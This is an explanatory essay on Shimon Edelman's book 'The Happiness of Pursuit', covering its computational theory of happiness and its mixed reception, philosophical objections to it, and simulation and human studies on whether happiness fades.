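# Shimon Edelman's "The Happiness of Pursuit": a computational account of the good life

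## What is the book, and how was it received?

*The Happiness of Pursuit: What Neuroscience Can Teach Us About the Good Life* is a popular science book by Shimon Edelman, a professor of psychology at Cornell University. Basic Books published it at the start of 2012. Edelman argues that the mind is literally a bundle of computations and that their main use is foresight, which means finding regularities in past experience and using them to anticipate the future and act on it. In his account, creatures that feel good when they learn and explore become better at foresight and survive more often, so evolution has left humans with a happiness that rewards effort and then fades. He therefore recommends enjoying happiness and moving on, advice he sums up as "when fishing for happiness, catch and release."

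### The author and the book

Edelman is a computer scientist by training. He was born in the Soviet Union, and his family moved to Israel in 1973. He took an engineering degree at the Technion, served in the army, and finished a doctorate at the Weizmann Institute in 1988. The early publications on his CV are almost all about vision. In 1990, for instance, he and Tomaso Poggio described in *Nature* a network that learns to recognise three-dimensional objects. He later turned to language, with a 2005 paper on how a program can learn natural languages without supervision, and then to consciousness. His approach hardly changes between subjects. He asks what a system has to work out to see a chair or pick up a grammar, and then tries to specify the procedure.

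Edelman set out that approach in a textbook, *Computing the Mind* (2008), which he had been teaching from at Cornell since 2006. *The Happiness of Pursuit* presents much of the same material for general readers and adds the question of what makes a good life.

In Salon's *The neuroscience of happiness*, Edelman said he wanted to know why he felt restless when he should have been content, even while sitting on a mountaintop and looking at the countryside. He told the story again at a bookshop in Ithaca, New York. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Professor's Book Studies Happiness* (2012), the idea for the book came to him on a hike during a sabbatical, when he was enjoying a beautiful view but felt a "nagging urge" to leave. Else (2012), in *Searching for the algorithm of happiness*, a review for *New Scientist*, traces the project further back, to a Christopher Logue poem that Edelman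 came upon at age eight in a story about people trying to write an algorithm for happiness.

Wellcome Collection's *The happiness of pursuit*, a library record, lists the titles of the seven chapters, which are more playful than informative, so a chapter's subject sometimes has to be inferred. "Home Is Where the Mind Is" seems to introduce life as a journey and the facts about time and predictability that make foresight worth having. "Computing the Mind" presents cognition as computation. "The Republic of Soul" probably deals with perception, emotion and action, and "Learning to Think for Yourself" with memory and thinking. "You Can Talk to Me" is about language. "Nobody, at Home" is about the self, and its title puns on the false name Odysseus gives the Cyclops. In the last chapter, "An Irresistible Call to Depart", Edelman returns to happiness and the trouble with storing it. A reader on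 Goodreads' *The Happiness of Pursuit* quotes him there as doubting that a happy situation, even if recreated in every detail, would feel as happy the second time.

The book draws throughout on Homer, Shakespeare, Borges, science fiction and at least one film, *One Week*, about a man with cancer who rides west on a motorcycle. He asks a hiker what she would do with one week to live, and she says she would do what she is doing now. Edelman told Salon that he could think of no better definition of true happiness. He also saw the risk in so many allusions, since he closes the book with a mock review that makes fun of its faults.

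### The basic concepts

A process computes when it turns information into other information according to a rule. In one of Edelman's examples, a shopper choosing a checkout lane counts the people in each queue, glances at their carts, draws on her memory of other queues, and joins the lane that should move fastest. In another, a baseball pitcher's brain must keep track of where his body is and direct his shoulder through several angles while anticipating the path of the ball. Kirkus Reviews (2011) reported that Edelman asks readers to drop the computer metaphor and accept that the mind is "computational in the literal sense". The shopper's brain actually estimates waiting times, and on Edelman's view a mind consists of operations of this sort.

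If that is right, it may not matter what carries out the operations. An abacus and a pocket calculator can both add seven and five, though one uses beads and the other transistors. Substrate independence, which philosophers call functionalism, is the view that a mind likewise depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Edelman argued for it in a telephone interview with Salon. He and the interviewer each look at a hand and count five fingers. Both now have the number five in mind, yet they share no neurons, so what they have in common must be something that their neurons do. But he guessed that philosophers of mind were split "maybe 50/50", noted that Hilary Putnam, who gave functionalism its formal statement, had later repudiated it, and left open how much one can change a system before disrupting the mind in it.

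In a passage that Maria Popova quotes in The Marginalian's *The Happiness of Pursuit*, Edelman writes that a system must have the capacity for phenomenal experience before it can be happy, or have any feeling at all about what it perceives, thinks or does. Phenomenal experience is the felt side of a state. For example, a thermostat and a person can both register that a room is at 35 degrees, but the person also feels hot.

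Valence is the goodness or badness of a state for the system that is in it. The sensation of hot water has positive valence in a bath after a winter walk, but negative valence when a tap scalds you. Researchers can model this kind of valuation without modelling feeling. In *Between Pleasure and Contentment* (2016), Gao and Edelman simulated a population of foraging agents that, they say, obviously have no subjective experience. The agents have a set of numbers that record how well or badly things have gone for them, and those numbers influence what they do next.

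Two of the numbers represent two kinds of happiness. Hedonic well-being, or H, is how good things are at the moment, and psychologists measure it with questions such as "How happy are you right now?" Eudaimonic well-being, or E, is longer-term contentment, which they measure by asking people how happy they are with their lives in general. A new parent who is awake at four in the morning might rate the first low and the second high. In the simulations, Gao and Edelman calculate E by averaging H over a stretch of remembered time, with adjustments that let upswings and downswings count differently. Without the adjustments, an agent whose H over four days was 6, 4, 2 and 0 has an E of 3, so it is still moderately content on the last day, when its H is 0.

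This is a thin notion of eudaimonia. *Why are hedonists less happy than eudaimonists* describes the usual sense of the word as self-actualisation, meaning and the fulfilment of one's potential, and an average of past moments contains none of those. Someone who had spent ten years in idle comfort would have a high E by Edelman's formula, but most philosophers in the eudaimonist tradition would consider that person a failure.

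The remaining concept is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards and penalties. A puppy that gets a biscuit for sitting and nothing for jumping up will sit more often. Programs can learn in the same way, with a number as the reward. Scientists also use reinforcement learning to model how people and animals behave, and in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015), pleasure corresponds to the reward. This suits Edelman's project because it offers a way that feeling good could change what a creature does next, but it does not settle whether a program that receives a reward feels anything.

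### Reception

Professional reviews of the book were favorable and mostly short. Kirkus Reviews, a magazine that reviews books before publication, called it "an elegant tour de force" and gave it a star, which marks books of special merit. The magazine's editors later included it in their list of notable nonfiction for February 2012. But the review is almost entirely summary, and the reviewer does not ask whether the argument succeeds.

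Liz Else of *New Scientist* also reviewed the book warmly, with one reservation. She writes that Edelman "does not deliver an algorithm for happiness" in the end, but offers a coherent notion of the self instead. The publisher's sales page on HBG Academic leaves out the reservation by starting its extract partway through her sentence, just after the words about the algorithm.

That is a reason to be careful with the other newspaper praise on the page, which the publisher also chose and trimmed. The *Winnipeg Free Press* reviewer found Edelman's explanations of the mind "dense but fascinating" and thought him especially good on how people recognise faces and how babies learn language. The *Guardian* reviewer called the book "cultured and often witty" but described its conclusion as "proverbial advice", which seems less complimentary. The extracts from reviews in *Nature*, the *Toronto Star*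 and *Greater Good* are favourable.

Endorsements are a different kind of evidence, because publishers solicit them. BookBrowse's *The Happiness of Pursuit* includes pre-publication endorsements from the neuroscientist David Eagleman and the philosophers Dan Lloyd and Ben-Ami Scharfstein. Scharfstein's is the most substantive of the three. He describes happiness in Edelman's sense as an unceasing activity that pauses to savour success when it reaches its goal, then has to find a new one.

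The fullest independent account is Popova's admiring essay of March 2012 in The Marginalian, which is valuable mainly for its long quotations. Her own summary of the message, "Stop and smell the roses", is less reliable. It is close to the opposite of Edelman's experience on the mountaintop, where he had every reason to stay but wanted to move on. *Happiness Isn’t A Place* (2012), on Andrew Sullivan's blog The Dish, is closer to the book's point. It includes a passage in which someone seeking happiness comes home, grows restless, and is tempted into another journey.

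Edelman's January 2012 interview with Salon caused the closest thing to a public dispute. The interviewer, Lucy McKeon, asked him about Buddhist meditation, which aims to quiet the mind into contentment. Edelman answered that anyone who succeeds in following the Buddhist precepts, and so ceases to desire, ceases to be human. Some Buddhists took offence and read this as a criticism of the Dalai Lama. The Cornell Daily Sun reported that Edelman, speaking at the bookshop in Ithaca, said he had meant the reverse, and that the Dalai Lama's ability to rise above suffering and happiness makes him more human. This reply is hard to reconcile with the interview. The dispute also bears on the book's argument, because lasting contentment is the obvious alternative to catch and release, and if some people do attain it, restlessness is not simply part of being human.

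An Italian translation of the book appeared in January 2013, and Edelman spoke at the Rome Science Festival that month. In July he gave a public lecture at Cornell. Culture Unplugged's *The Happiness of Pursuit* summarizes a 59-minute Cornell lecture from that year, subtitled "Machineries of Joy", in which he covered the evolutionary basis, cognitive mechanisms and social dynamics of happiness and offered thoughts on what people can and should do to promote it. He had told Salon that he did not attempt very specific advice in the book, so the lecture went further on this point.

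Ordinary readers liked the book much less than the critics did. On Goodreads, the most common rating is two stars (34 of 110), and the average is about 3.1 out of five. At least five of the site's 19 reviewers did not finish it. The marketing is partly to blame. The publisher calls the seven words "the keys to being happy", and other jacket text, reproduced on Open Library, raises the prospect of working out how to compute happiness. People who bought the book for that got a short course in cognitive science. One disappointed reader advised others to pretend the book was *Computing the Mind*.

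Other complaints are about the writing. An Italian reader counted, not quite seriously, 60 pages of vague technical discussion and 25 of needless quotation from Shakespeare and Homer, and liked only the mock review at the end. Another quoted a sentence, apparently from the mock review, about readers who have to juggle "flying marmots, cameo appearances of movie comedians, lovesick yeast, and whatnot", and said it expressed her own reaction. A few readers enjoyed this mixture. Two criticized the claim about computation itself, one because Edelman extends it to a thrown rock, which he says computes its own trajectory.

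Those two amateur reviewers engaged more with the book's substance than any professional reviewer did. Little criticism of it appeared in print, and there seems to be no hostile review by a critic or an academic. Scholars appear to have made little use of the book. Gao and Edelman cite it in 2016 for the idea that evolution acts on the mind through happiness, but this is a self-citation by Edelman.

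## How does the book get from computation to happiness?

Edelman spreads his argument over seven chapters, with many detours. Without the detours it has six steps:

1. Minds are computations.
2. Time runs one way, life is fragile, and the past is a guide to the future, though only up to a point.
3. Brains therefore evolved for foresight, which they achieve by learning the statistics of the world.
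4. Evolution rewards successful effort and learning with brief happiness, because creatures that get such rewards learn better.
5. A reward of this kind needs a self that feels.
6. Lasting happiness therefore lies in continued pursuit and gradual self-change, and not in reaching a goal.

Five of these claims are about what minds are and how they came to be that way. The last is about how to live, and it is the hardest to derive from the others.

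### The machinery of foresight

Edelman describes what a mind does in several ways. The example of a cyclist planning her first ride to the coast makes it easier to see how these descriptions fit together.

She starts by looking at the sky. Suppose it rains on 20 of every 100 summer days where she lives, and dark morning clouds appear on 16 of those 20 wet days and on 16 of the 80 dry ones. Half of the 32 days with dark clouds are wet, so seeing the clouds should raise her estimate of rain from 20% to 50%, and she packs a raincoat. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, which the book draws on, according to Salon. She has never done the calculation, but on Edelman's account her brain has learned the statistics and does something equivalent.

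Once the cyclist is on the road, she has to keep choosing what to do. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian, Edelman compares behaviour to a ball rolling towards the deepest valleys in a landscape of possibilities that keeps changing shape. At a fork, the coast road is the deeper valley because it is shorter. When she gets hungry, the side road to a village with a bakery becomes deeper. What she sees and wants shapes the landscape, and the ball's path is her behaviour. A real ball would stop in the nearest hollow, even with a deeper one over the next ridge, so the landscape has to keep shifting to keep the ball moving, which more or less builds restlessness into the picture.

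The cyclist's plan for the day also depends on episodic memory, which is memory for the events of one's own life. Edelman thinks it probably evolved from way-finding, since it relies so heavily on where things happened. A mind that can store a map of places can also store a map of possibilities and travel through it in imagination, which is why he calls episodic memory a "space-time machine". The cyclist remembers running out of water on a long climb last year. She notices a similar climb on today's route, imagines being thirsty at noon, and takes a second bottle. Edelman thinks people can also use episodic memory to look for happiness and to harvest it. He told Salon that experiences are a better purchase than goods because people can revisit and enjoy them repeatedly. This is hard to reconcile with catch and release, since it implies that people can keep some of the happiness they find.

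Language gives her access to other people's memories. When a neighbour tells her that the last ferry leaves at six, she learns in seconds what she might otherwise have learned by missing it and being stranded overnight. According to Edelman, mastering a language takes the same two abilities as the rest of cognition. The first is finding patterns and relating them to a wider context, including other people's experience. The second is using that understanding to anticipate what comes next.

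Over the years the cyclist has also learned that she sets off too fast, hates traffic, and cheers up after coffee. Edelman calls a lasting cluster of such self-knowledge "the effective Self". He does not think there is a separate self that possesses it. In the Salon interview he described the self as a web of cause and effect within a larger web, and said he found it liberating to give up the idea of a unified self with free will.

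She reaches the sea and is delighted. The ride has also changed the cluster a little, because she now knows she can cover the distance. By evening the delight has faded and she is looking at a map of the next bay.

### Does a mind have to be a computation?

Edelman guessed that about half of all philosophers of mind rejected his starting point, and he knew that Putnam had given it up. His five-fingers argument proves less than he needs, because both people counting have human brains made of the same kind of cells. The example shows that the particular neurons don't matter, but it leaves open whether neurons of some kind do.

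Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize, that the brain's materials may well matter. He disputes the assumption that the right computation is enough to produce consciousness. Computer designers separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines. Evolution had no reason to do this, and in a brain it is hard to separate what the system does from what it is. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear the waste products of their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. An algorithm also stays the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, whereas a living cell has to keep itself going from moment to moment. Seth points out that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. A simulated brain would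 be conscious only if consciousness were a matter of computation, which is the point in dispute.

Seth also borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder. The governor on a steam engine has two heavy balls that swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which closes a valve and slows the engine down. It regulates speed without calculating anything. Researchers who think minds work more like governors than computers describe them with the mathematics of continuous change, and Edelman's ball on a shifting landscape would suit their approach very well.

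This is less of a problem for Edelman than it looks, because he uses "computation" much more broadly than Seth does. He told Stanton (2013), a reporter for The Cornell Daily Sun, that the universe is "a giant computer" working out its own state from moment to moment. In that sense, a governor and a brain both compute. But if everything computes, saying that minds compute doesn't set them apart. Edelman's answer, in the same interview, was that cognition is a special kind of computation in which one part of the world represents another. For example, the cyclist's memory represents the hill, while a thrown rock doesn't represent anything. The distinction is reasonable, but it no longer supports substrate independence, because a process can be a computation in this broad sense and still depend on the material that carries it out.

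Seth's objection hardly affects the account of human happiness, because the rest of the argument needs only the premise that people's brains learn from experience and anticipate the future. That is true whether or not silicon could do the same. The objection does challenge the extension to machines, though Seth grants that his view is a minority one and might be wrong.

### Why the reward fades

The facts about time are the least controversial part of the book, although Edelman overstates one of them. He writes that on a short enough time scale things are "guaranteed" to stay as they are or to keep changing as before, because of the physical inertia of the universe. David Hume objected that no number of past regularities can guarantee the next one. A guarantee is also hard to reconcile with Edelman's own point about fragility, that something terrible can happen in a flash. His argument does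 not need one, because natural selection works on averages, and it is enough that animals that relied on regularities usually did better than those that did not.

It is less obvious that foresight is what brains are for. Edelman himself mentions migratory birds that anticipate winter by responding to the first frost, without learning any statistics. Seth thinks a brain's main function is to keep its body alive by holding heart rate, blood oxygen and so on where they need to be. But he also thinks the brain does this by predicting the body's state, so his view is closer to Edelman's than it sounds. Good foresight also requires more than counting which things occur together. Umbrellas and wet roads occur together, but closing the umbrellas will not dry the roads. Edelman accepts this, and writes that understanding and foresight both depend on knowing the causal structure of the world.

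Edelman writes that people get "transient" happiness from effort and success because creatures with such rewards learn better and are less likely to die out, not because anyone is entitled to it. If the cyclist's delight at reaching the sea never faded, she would have less reason to go anywhere else or to learn anything more.

This story is plausible, but it would fit almost any facts, whether happiness lasted an hour or a year. Hunger and fear also get animals moving, as Edelman allows when he calls happiness and misery a two-pronged stimulus. Pleasure might instead fade because nervous systems generally respond less to anything that stays the same. Finding out whether happiness does fade, and how fast, requires experiments and studies of people.

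Edelman is also unclear about when the reward arrives. He described flow to Salon as enjoyment of an activity that is challenging without being frustrating, which places the reward during the effort. In the same answer he said that success brings a feeling of well-being and excitement, which places it at the end. The Cornell Daily Sun reported him as saying that the joy is not necessarily in the catch but in the prospect of another one, which places it before the next effort begins. All three may be real, but the advice to keep pursuing depends heavily on the first, because a cyclist who enjoys only arriving would do better to take the train than to pedal for hours.

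### What is feeling for?

The argument so far has not required feeling. Gao and Edelman's foraging agents managed with a "happiness" that was only a number. Edelman also needs feeling, because happiness has to be felt. He argues that evolution supplied it because creatures with selves that feel have a competitive edge over zombies, which feel nothing, and that this explains why zombies are rare.

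In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly as a conscious person does but has no experience. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, point out that if such a being is possible, feeling can bring no adaptive benefit, since natural selection acts only on what an organism does. Conversely, they add, if feeling does something that nothing else could do, a creature without it would behave differently, and zombies in this sense are impossible. The zombies in Edelman's joke must be creatures that lack feeling and behave worse for it, because the philosophers' kind would compete just as well as we do.

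The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that there was any such job. He remarked that consciousness seems to be "among the chronically unemployed", because as far as anybody knows our minds could do everything just as well without it (quoted in Humphrey 2025, *Phenomenal consciousness*). *The social origins of consciousness* (2025) recounts William James's argument against this kind of view. What is good for the body generally feels good, and what harms it generally feels bad. If feelings had no effects, burning might just as well feel thrilling and breathing agonizing. James's argument is a good reason to think that an animal's valuations matter to its survival, but a weaker reason to think that the animal has to feel them.

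Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, try to fill that gap. An animal cannot observe its own fitness, which depends on such things as the genes of the next generation, so it needs a stand-in, which they propose is feeling. On this view, hunger is unpleasant because an empty stomach has usually been bad for animals. They contrast the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove with the pain that arrives afterwards, which makes the person care about avoiding another burn. Patients with pain asymbolia, a condition that can follow brain damage, still register an injury but no longer mind it, and they do little to protect themselves.

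This is the best support available for Edelman's claim, and it also involves the self, since Moncoucy and colleagues think that a state can be good or bad only for someone. They concede that unconscious systems could in principle signal value too, but reply that people come to seek experiences for their own sake, so the experience must have some effect. This reply isn't decisive, because a program can also learn to maximize its own reward signal. They also cite experiments in which people needed conscious awareness to learn even simple lessons from reward. These experiments are more directly relevant, although being aware of a shape on a screen is different from being pleased by a reward.

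Humphrey gives feeling a different role, concluding that sensations give an animal a self that matters to it. He worked with a monkey named Helen, who had lost her primary visual cortex but learned to run around obstacles and pick up peanuts, though she stumbled when she was frightened. A human patient with similar damage could guess the position and shape of objects he insisted he could not see, and he took no credit for the guesses. If Humphrey is right, Edelman's cluster of knowledge is only part of a self, since a notebook could hold the cyclist's facts about herself without feeling anything.

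Edelman's view has become more cautious. In 2016 he and Gao assumed that subjectivity evolved to connect the outcomes of actions to motivation. Five years later, Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman argued in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* that it is not enough to assume that feeling makes an agent better motivated, because an engineer can tie motivation directly to outcomes. For example, a self-driving car can learn to avoid danger without being afraid.

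They suggest a new function for pain, on the hypothesis that several plans compete for control of the body and each gains from being chosen. A person reaching for blackberries through thorns has one plan for pushing on and another for pulling back. To identify which plans deserve confidence, the system imposes the same penalty on any plan that takes control. Plans whose confidence has proved justified have built up enough reserves to bear the penalty, while overconfident ones run out. Biologists explain the peacock's tail in much the same way, as a burden that only a fit bird can bear and that is therefore hard to fake. On this hypothesis, pain is the loss of reserves when the penalty is imposed, and good feelings replenish them.

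The proposal is ingenious and gives happiness a role that reward alone does not cover. But a system could presumably keep such accounts without feeling anything, an objection Kolodny and colleagues raise themselves. They reply that, on their preferred theory, feeling is a certain pattern of activity in the system. As for why felt pain should work better than wiring that suppresses the bad plan directly, they answer that "it isn't necessarily" better, and that it may have evolved by chance and persisted. This falls far short of showing that feeling gives a competitive edge over zombies.

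### From survival to the good life

Even if everything up to this point is true, it does not follow that anyone should live by pursuit. Hume observed that writers slip from what is to what ought to be without explaining how, and Edelman's argument is open to the same complaint. Evolution tuned the reward to keep our ancestors alive and reproducing, whether or not their lives were good.

Moncoucy and colleagues give the example of sugar, whose sweetness was a useful guide when energy was scarce but now leads people to overeat. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle in economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The pleasure of pursuit could go wrong in the same way. A gambler at a slot machine is always in pursuit, lets go of every win, and is soon ready to chase another. When someone at the bookshop in Ithaca asked Edelman whether happiness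 has a dark side, he replied, "Not in my book." He can still object to the gambler's pursuit, because the happiness he recommends comes from learning and from peaceful, gradual self-change, and a slot machine teaches very little. But he is then judging evolved rewards by a standard other than how strongly they attract people, and evolution did not supply that standard.

His most promising reply is more modest. In his interview with Stanton, he compared the mind to a car, which most people drive without knowing how it works, though anyone who wants it to run better has to understand the engine. On this reading, the book advises that if you want to be happy, and happiness works as it describes, you should not expect happiness to last. Hume would not object to conditional advice of this kind. But the advice is only as good as the book's account of how happiness works, and it does not establish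 that happiness is the thing to want most. In *The pursuit of happiness*, a 2022 simulation study, the agents that earned the most reward tended to be moderately unhappy, so even in a simple simulated world, doing well does not always mean feeling well.

People may also be bad at following such advice. *The Pursuit of Unhappiness*, by the philosopher Daniel Haybron, argues that people often misjudge how happy they are and have little skill at becoming happier, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Edelman would partly agree. He told Salon that an obsession with happiness will not make you happy, which suggests that the cyclist should aim for the coast and let happiness come along the way. His slogan about fishing for happiness makes this less clear.

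Robert Wright starts from very similar facts and gives nearly the opposite advice. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, his *Why Buddhism Is True* argues that evolution has filled us with illusions that keep us on a hedonic treadmill, chasing satisfactions that do not last, and that meditation helps us see through these illusions. Edelman agrees that the rewards fade and that the self is in some sense an illusion, but he recommends enjoying the chase. We cannot tell from the facts about evolution which of them is right.

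### Restlessness or contentment?

Edelman told Salon that whoever ceases to desire is "no longer human", meaning that psychology describes ordinary human minds and that a mind without desire would need its own psychology. This is a fair limit on the theory but a weak objection to Buddhism, because calling a state inhuman does not make it worse than ours. Edelman himself soon backed away from the objection.

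His answer also contains a counterexample: the Buddha, he said, supposedly remained involved with humanity in order to teach. Teaching is a pursuit, and someone who does it for decades has aims, makes plans and adjusts them to his students, so it must be possible to give up craving without giving up purpose. Edelman later moved in this direction. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (Agarwal and Edelman, 2020) takes Buddhist ideas about awareness as a model for machines that would keep their preferences without suffering.

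There is still a case for restlessness, but it only shows that people need motives, and motives need not be restless. "Motivation has to be there for everything else to happen," Edelman said in Ithaca, and a person who was content with everything might never learn a language or leave a bad job. But a gardener can want the beans to grow and still be happy while they are growing.

The hiker in *One Week*, who would spend her last week doing "what I'm doing now", is more like the gardener than like Edelman. Edelman could not have given her answer on his mountaintop, because he wanted to leave. By his account of the film, she gives it while sitting by a campfire with the motorcyclist, not while walking. If she had only a week, nothing she learned on the trail would improve her chances of survival, so she would go on because she likes it.

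One can describe her as both content and in pursuit. Aristotle distinguished activities such as building a house, which are incomplete until they are over, from activities such as seeing, which are complete at every moment. Hiking for its own sake is of the second sort. The hiker keeps moving, but she doesn't need to reach a summit for the walk to be worthwhile, so she has nothing to catch or release. This is probably the most attractive version of Edelman's ideal, and it is much closer to contentment than his slogan suggests. But the example is a line from a film script and covers only a week, and she might feel the nagging urge to leave by the end of the month.

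## Does the evidence support the happiness of pursuit?

Four years after the book, Gao and Edelman published a foraging simulation that turns part of the book's argument into explicit rules. In the simulation, 400 agents searched for food on a 200-by-200 map. At the end of each generation, the fitter half had offspring that inherited their traits, and all the parents died. Fitness was the food an agent had eaten minus the energy it had spent. Happiness did not count towards fitness, so a happiness-related trait could spread only by leading agents to food.

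Each day an agent combined its momentary well-being, H, and its longer-term contentment, E, into a motivation, M:

M = cH + (1 − c)E

The trait c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the present gets in M. If M is above a threshold, the agent ventures far in a random direction. Otherwise it searches nearby. An agent having a bad day after a good week might have an H of 1, an E of 4 and a threshold of 2.5. If c is 0.3, M is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4, or 3.1, and the agent ventures far. If c is 0.7, M is only 1.9, and it searches nearby.

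The threshold of 2.5 is just an illustration. In the simulation, the threshold is a weighted average of the agent's own past motivation, so an agent ranges far when it is more motivated than usual. An agent whose well-being never changed would never range far, however high that well-being was. This resembles Edelman's claim that lasting happiness would keep creatures at home, but the simulation can't be evidence for that claim, because the result follows from the way he and Gao wrote the rule. The rule also conflicts with the book in that high well-being sends these agents out and low well-being keeps them close, whereas in the book people get moving because their happiness has faded.

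### Six experiments with foragers

In each experiment, Gao and Edelman gave groups of agents different values of one trait and watched which group took over. They used four maps, on which food was scattered and scarce, scattered and average, patchy and average, or patchy and abundant, and ran each experiment ten times. The populations tended to settle after about 40 generations.

| Trait that varied | Winner when food was scarce | Winner when food was abundant |
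|---|---|---|
| 1. Weight on H against E | Mostly E (c = 0.2) | Mostly H (c = 0.9) |
| 2. Boost to H from finding food | Large boost | Large boost, by a smaller margin |
| 3. Weight on comparison with eight other agents | Heavy (0.8) | Light (0.2 to 0.4) |
| 4. Length of memory for past H | Long (16 days) | No advantage for a long memory |
| 5. Outlook: weight on rises in H against falls | Positive | Positive |
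| 6. Outlook, when 70% of the items are poison | Negative | Negative |

The first result makes sense because empty days are common when food is scarce, and an agent that stays close to home after every one of them will miss food further away. Gao and Edelman explain the switch to H by the abundance of food, but patchiness seems to matter too. When the amount of food was average, a c of 0.7 did better than a c of 0.3 if the food was patchy, but neither had a clear advantage if it was scattered.

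In the fifth and sixth experiments, an agent with a positive outlook gave rises in H a weight of 2 and falls a weight of 0.5. If its H went up by 2 one day and down by 2 the next, it counted the rise as 4 and the fall as 1. An agent with a negative outlook did the reverse. The agent with the positive outlook did better on every map that held only food, and also when a tenth of the items were poison, but it did worse on every map when 70% were poison. The poison test may have been a late addition, since the summary that Gao and Edelman released with their code two months before publication mentions only five experiments. Without that test, the results would have suggested that a positive outlook is always better.

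Gao and Edelman contradict themselves about social comparison. They write in the abstract of their paper that comparing oneself with one's neighbours is more harmful when food is scarce, but their third experiment found that it helps when food is scarce and is a disadvantage when food is abundant. They repeat the mistake in the discussion, where they suggest, without support from the experiment, that people in hard times should envy their neighbours less.

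In the same passage they loosely compare their findings to a line of Laozi's in praise of contentment, and suggest that people facing scarcity or adversity should focus on longer-term well-being. This is a surprising moral from Edelman, who wrote *The Happiness of Pursuit*, since E is an average of past pleasure and has little to do with pursuit. When E does best under scarcity, the lesson is that it helps to remember more than today. The model comes closest to the book's idea in the experiments on outlook, where an agent's E rises because things are getting better.

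The agents also lack the ability to learn, which Edelman considers most important in the book. Their traits are fixed for life, and the population improves only because unsuccessful agents leave no descendants. Gao and Edelman had to search by hand for settings that let the population survive, though they say this was not too difficult. The claim in the book's title remains a conjecture that none of the six experiments tests. They expect that agents able to learn a model of their world, and driven by rewards generated inside themselves, would value the pursuit of happiness no less than its attainment.

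Agarwal and Edelman later cited the paper as suggesting that positive feeling alone motivates an agent less well than an alternation of positive and negative feeling, which matters for their proposals about machines. But the experiments weighted downswings by either 0.5 or 2, never zero, so they don't show how an agent that registered no downswings would do. On the maps without poison, the agents with the smaller weight did better.

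### Agents that learn

Later in 2016, a second paper, *Happiness as an intrinsic motivator in reinforcement learning* (Gao and Edelman, 2016), added the missing learning. It replaced the usual reward, which reflects only fitness, with one calculated from the agent's own H and E. Motivation that comes from rewards generated inside the agent is called intrinsic. In four experiments, agents that learned to explore and forage with a proper balance of H and E outperformed agents with the usual reward.

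This supports the book better than the first paper does, because Edelman's evolutionary story requires something like happiness to help a creature learn, but the support is still limited. Gao (2016) explains in *Hedonic and Eudaimonic Well-being Based Reward for Intrinsic Motivated Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the published code for the model, that the happier agents did better once the relative contributions of H and E had been optimised. A reward with more settings can be adjusted to suit a task in more ways, so it is not very surprising that the best mixture won. Agarwal and Edelman later described the result as a balance between happiness and unhappiness, but the balance in the paper's abstract is between momentary and longer-term well-being, and an agent could have both without being unhappy.

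Researchers unconnected to Edelman's project came closer to testing why happiness fades. In *The pursuit of happiness*, they gave learning agents a reward with up to three parts. The first was the ordinary reward, 1 for being at the food and 0 for most other places. The second was habituation, the ordinary reward minus what the agent had come to expect from that action in that place. The third was comparison, the ordinary reward minus a fixed aspiration. They treated the total as the agent's happiness but scored the agent only on the ordinary reward it collected.

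Comparing rewards with an aspiration can lead an agent to explore. In a corridor of four squares with food in the last, an agent with an aspiration of 0.95 gets 0 − 0.95 = −0.95 in the first square. The next square looks better because the agent has not tried it and still values it at 0. The agent lowers its value for each empty square it tries, so it keeps moving and soon reaches the food, where it gets 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. An ordinary agent values every empty square at 0, so it wanders back and forth until it happens on the food. On a 7-by-7 map with walls and hazards, the best comparing agents collected an average of 2,097 units of food reward in a lifetime, against 1,322 for ordinary agents.

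Habituation proved useful when the food moved. An ordinary agent that has long been eating in one place may value that place at close to 100, because it expects to keep eating there. An agent with both habituation and comparison comes to value it at about 1. When the food disappears, the ordinary agent keeps waiting, while the other soon leaves. On a map where the food moved every 1,250 steps, ordinary agents scored 840, habituating agents 1,483, comparing agents 2,669, and agents that did both 2,846. This is the best computational support for catch and release, since the agents that placed the least value on the food they had found were the quickest to look for more.

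But fading helped very little in a stable world. When the food stayed put and each meal sent the agent to a random square, habituating agents scored 385 and ordinary ones 383, while comparing agents scored 772. Most of the benefit throughout came from comparison, which makes the search unpleasant. In the corridor, the agent loses 0.95 for every empty square and gains 0.05 when it arrives. It keeps going because every square so far has fallen short of the level it compares against, which resembles restlessness more than enjoyment of the chase.

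The study also found drawbacks. On a sparser map, where every meal sent the agent back to the start, agents that made comparisons came to value the starting squares so negatively that they began to avoid the food as well. One took three steps to reach food that was one step away. When agents had to choose among ten options of nearly equal value, comparison made them less happy without increasing their earnings. When the options kept changing in value, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration at every step. Agents that did so earned the most, 34,609 against 32,220 for ordinary agents, but grew steadily less satisfied.

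Agents can also be made to explore without dissatisfaction. In the simplest of these choice tasks, a standard algorithm that tracks the uncertainty about each option beat every comparing agent. The researchers deliberately used simple learners that cannot plan, to see whether a better reward could make up for their limits. People can plan, so they may need less discontent to keep exploring, and Edelman in particular should expect foresight to prompt some of their exploration.

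### Does happiness fade in people?

In the best-known experiment on the subject, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*) had 26 people make 150 choices between sure amounts of money and gambles while lying in a brain scanner. After every two or three choices, the players rated their happiness at that moment. On average, their money grew from £20 to £28.51, but their happiness did not rise. It went from 60 to 54 on a scale of 100, a difference small enough to be chance.

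Recent expectations and surprises explained the ratings much better than total earnings did. A gamble with an even chance of £2 or nothing is worth £1 on average. Choosing it made people a little happier immediately, because they had something to look forward to. Winning was then a surprise of plus £1, and losing a surprise of minus £1. Surprises affected happiness more than expectations did. All these effects faded quickly. For a typical player, £1 won five choices ago had 8% of the influence of £1 just won.

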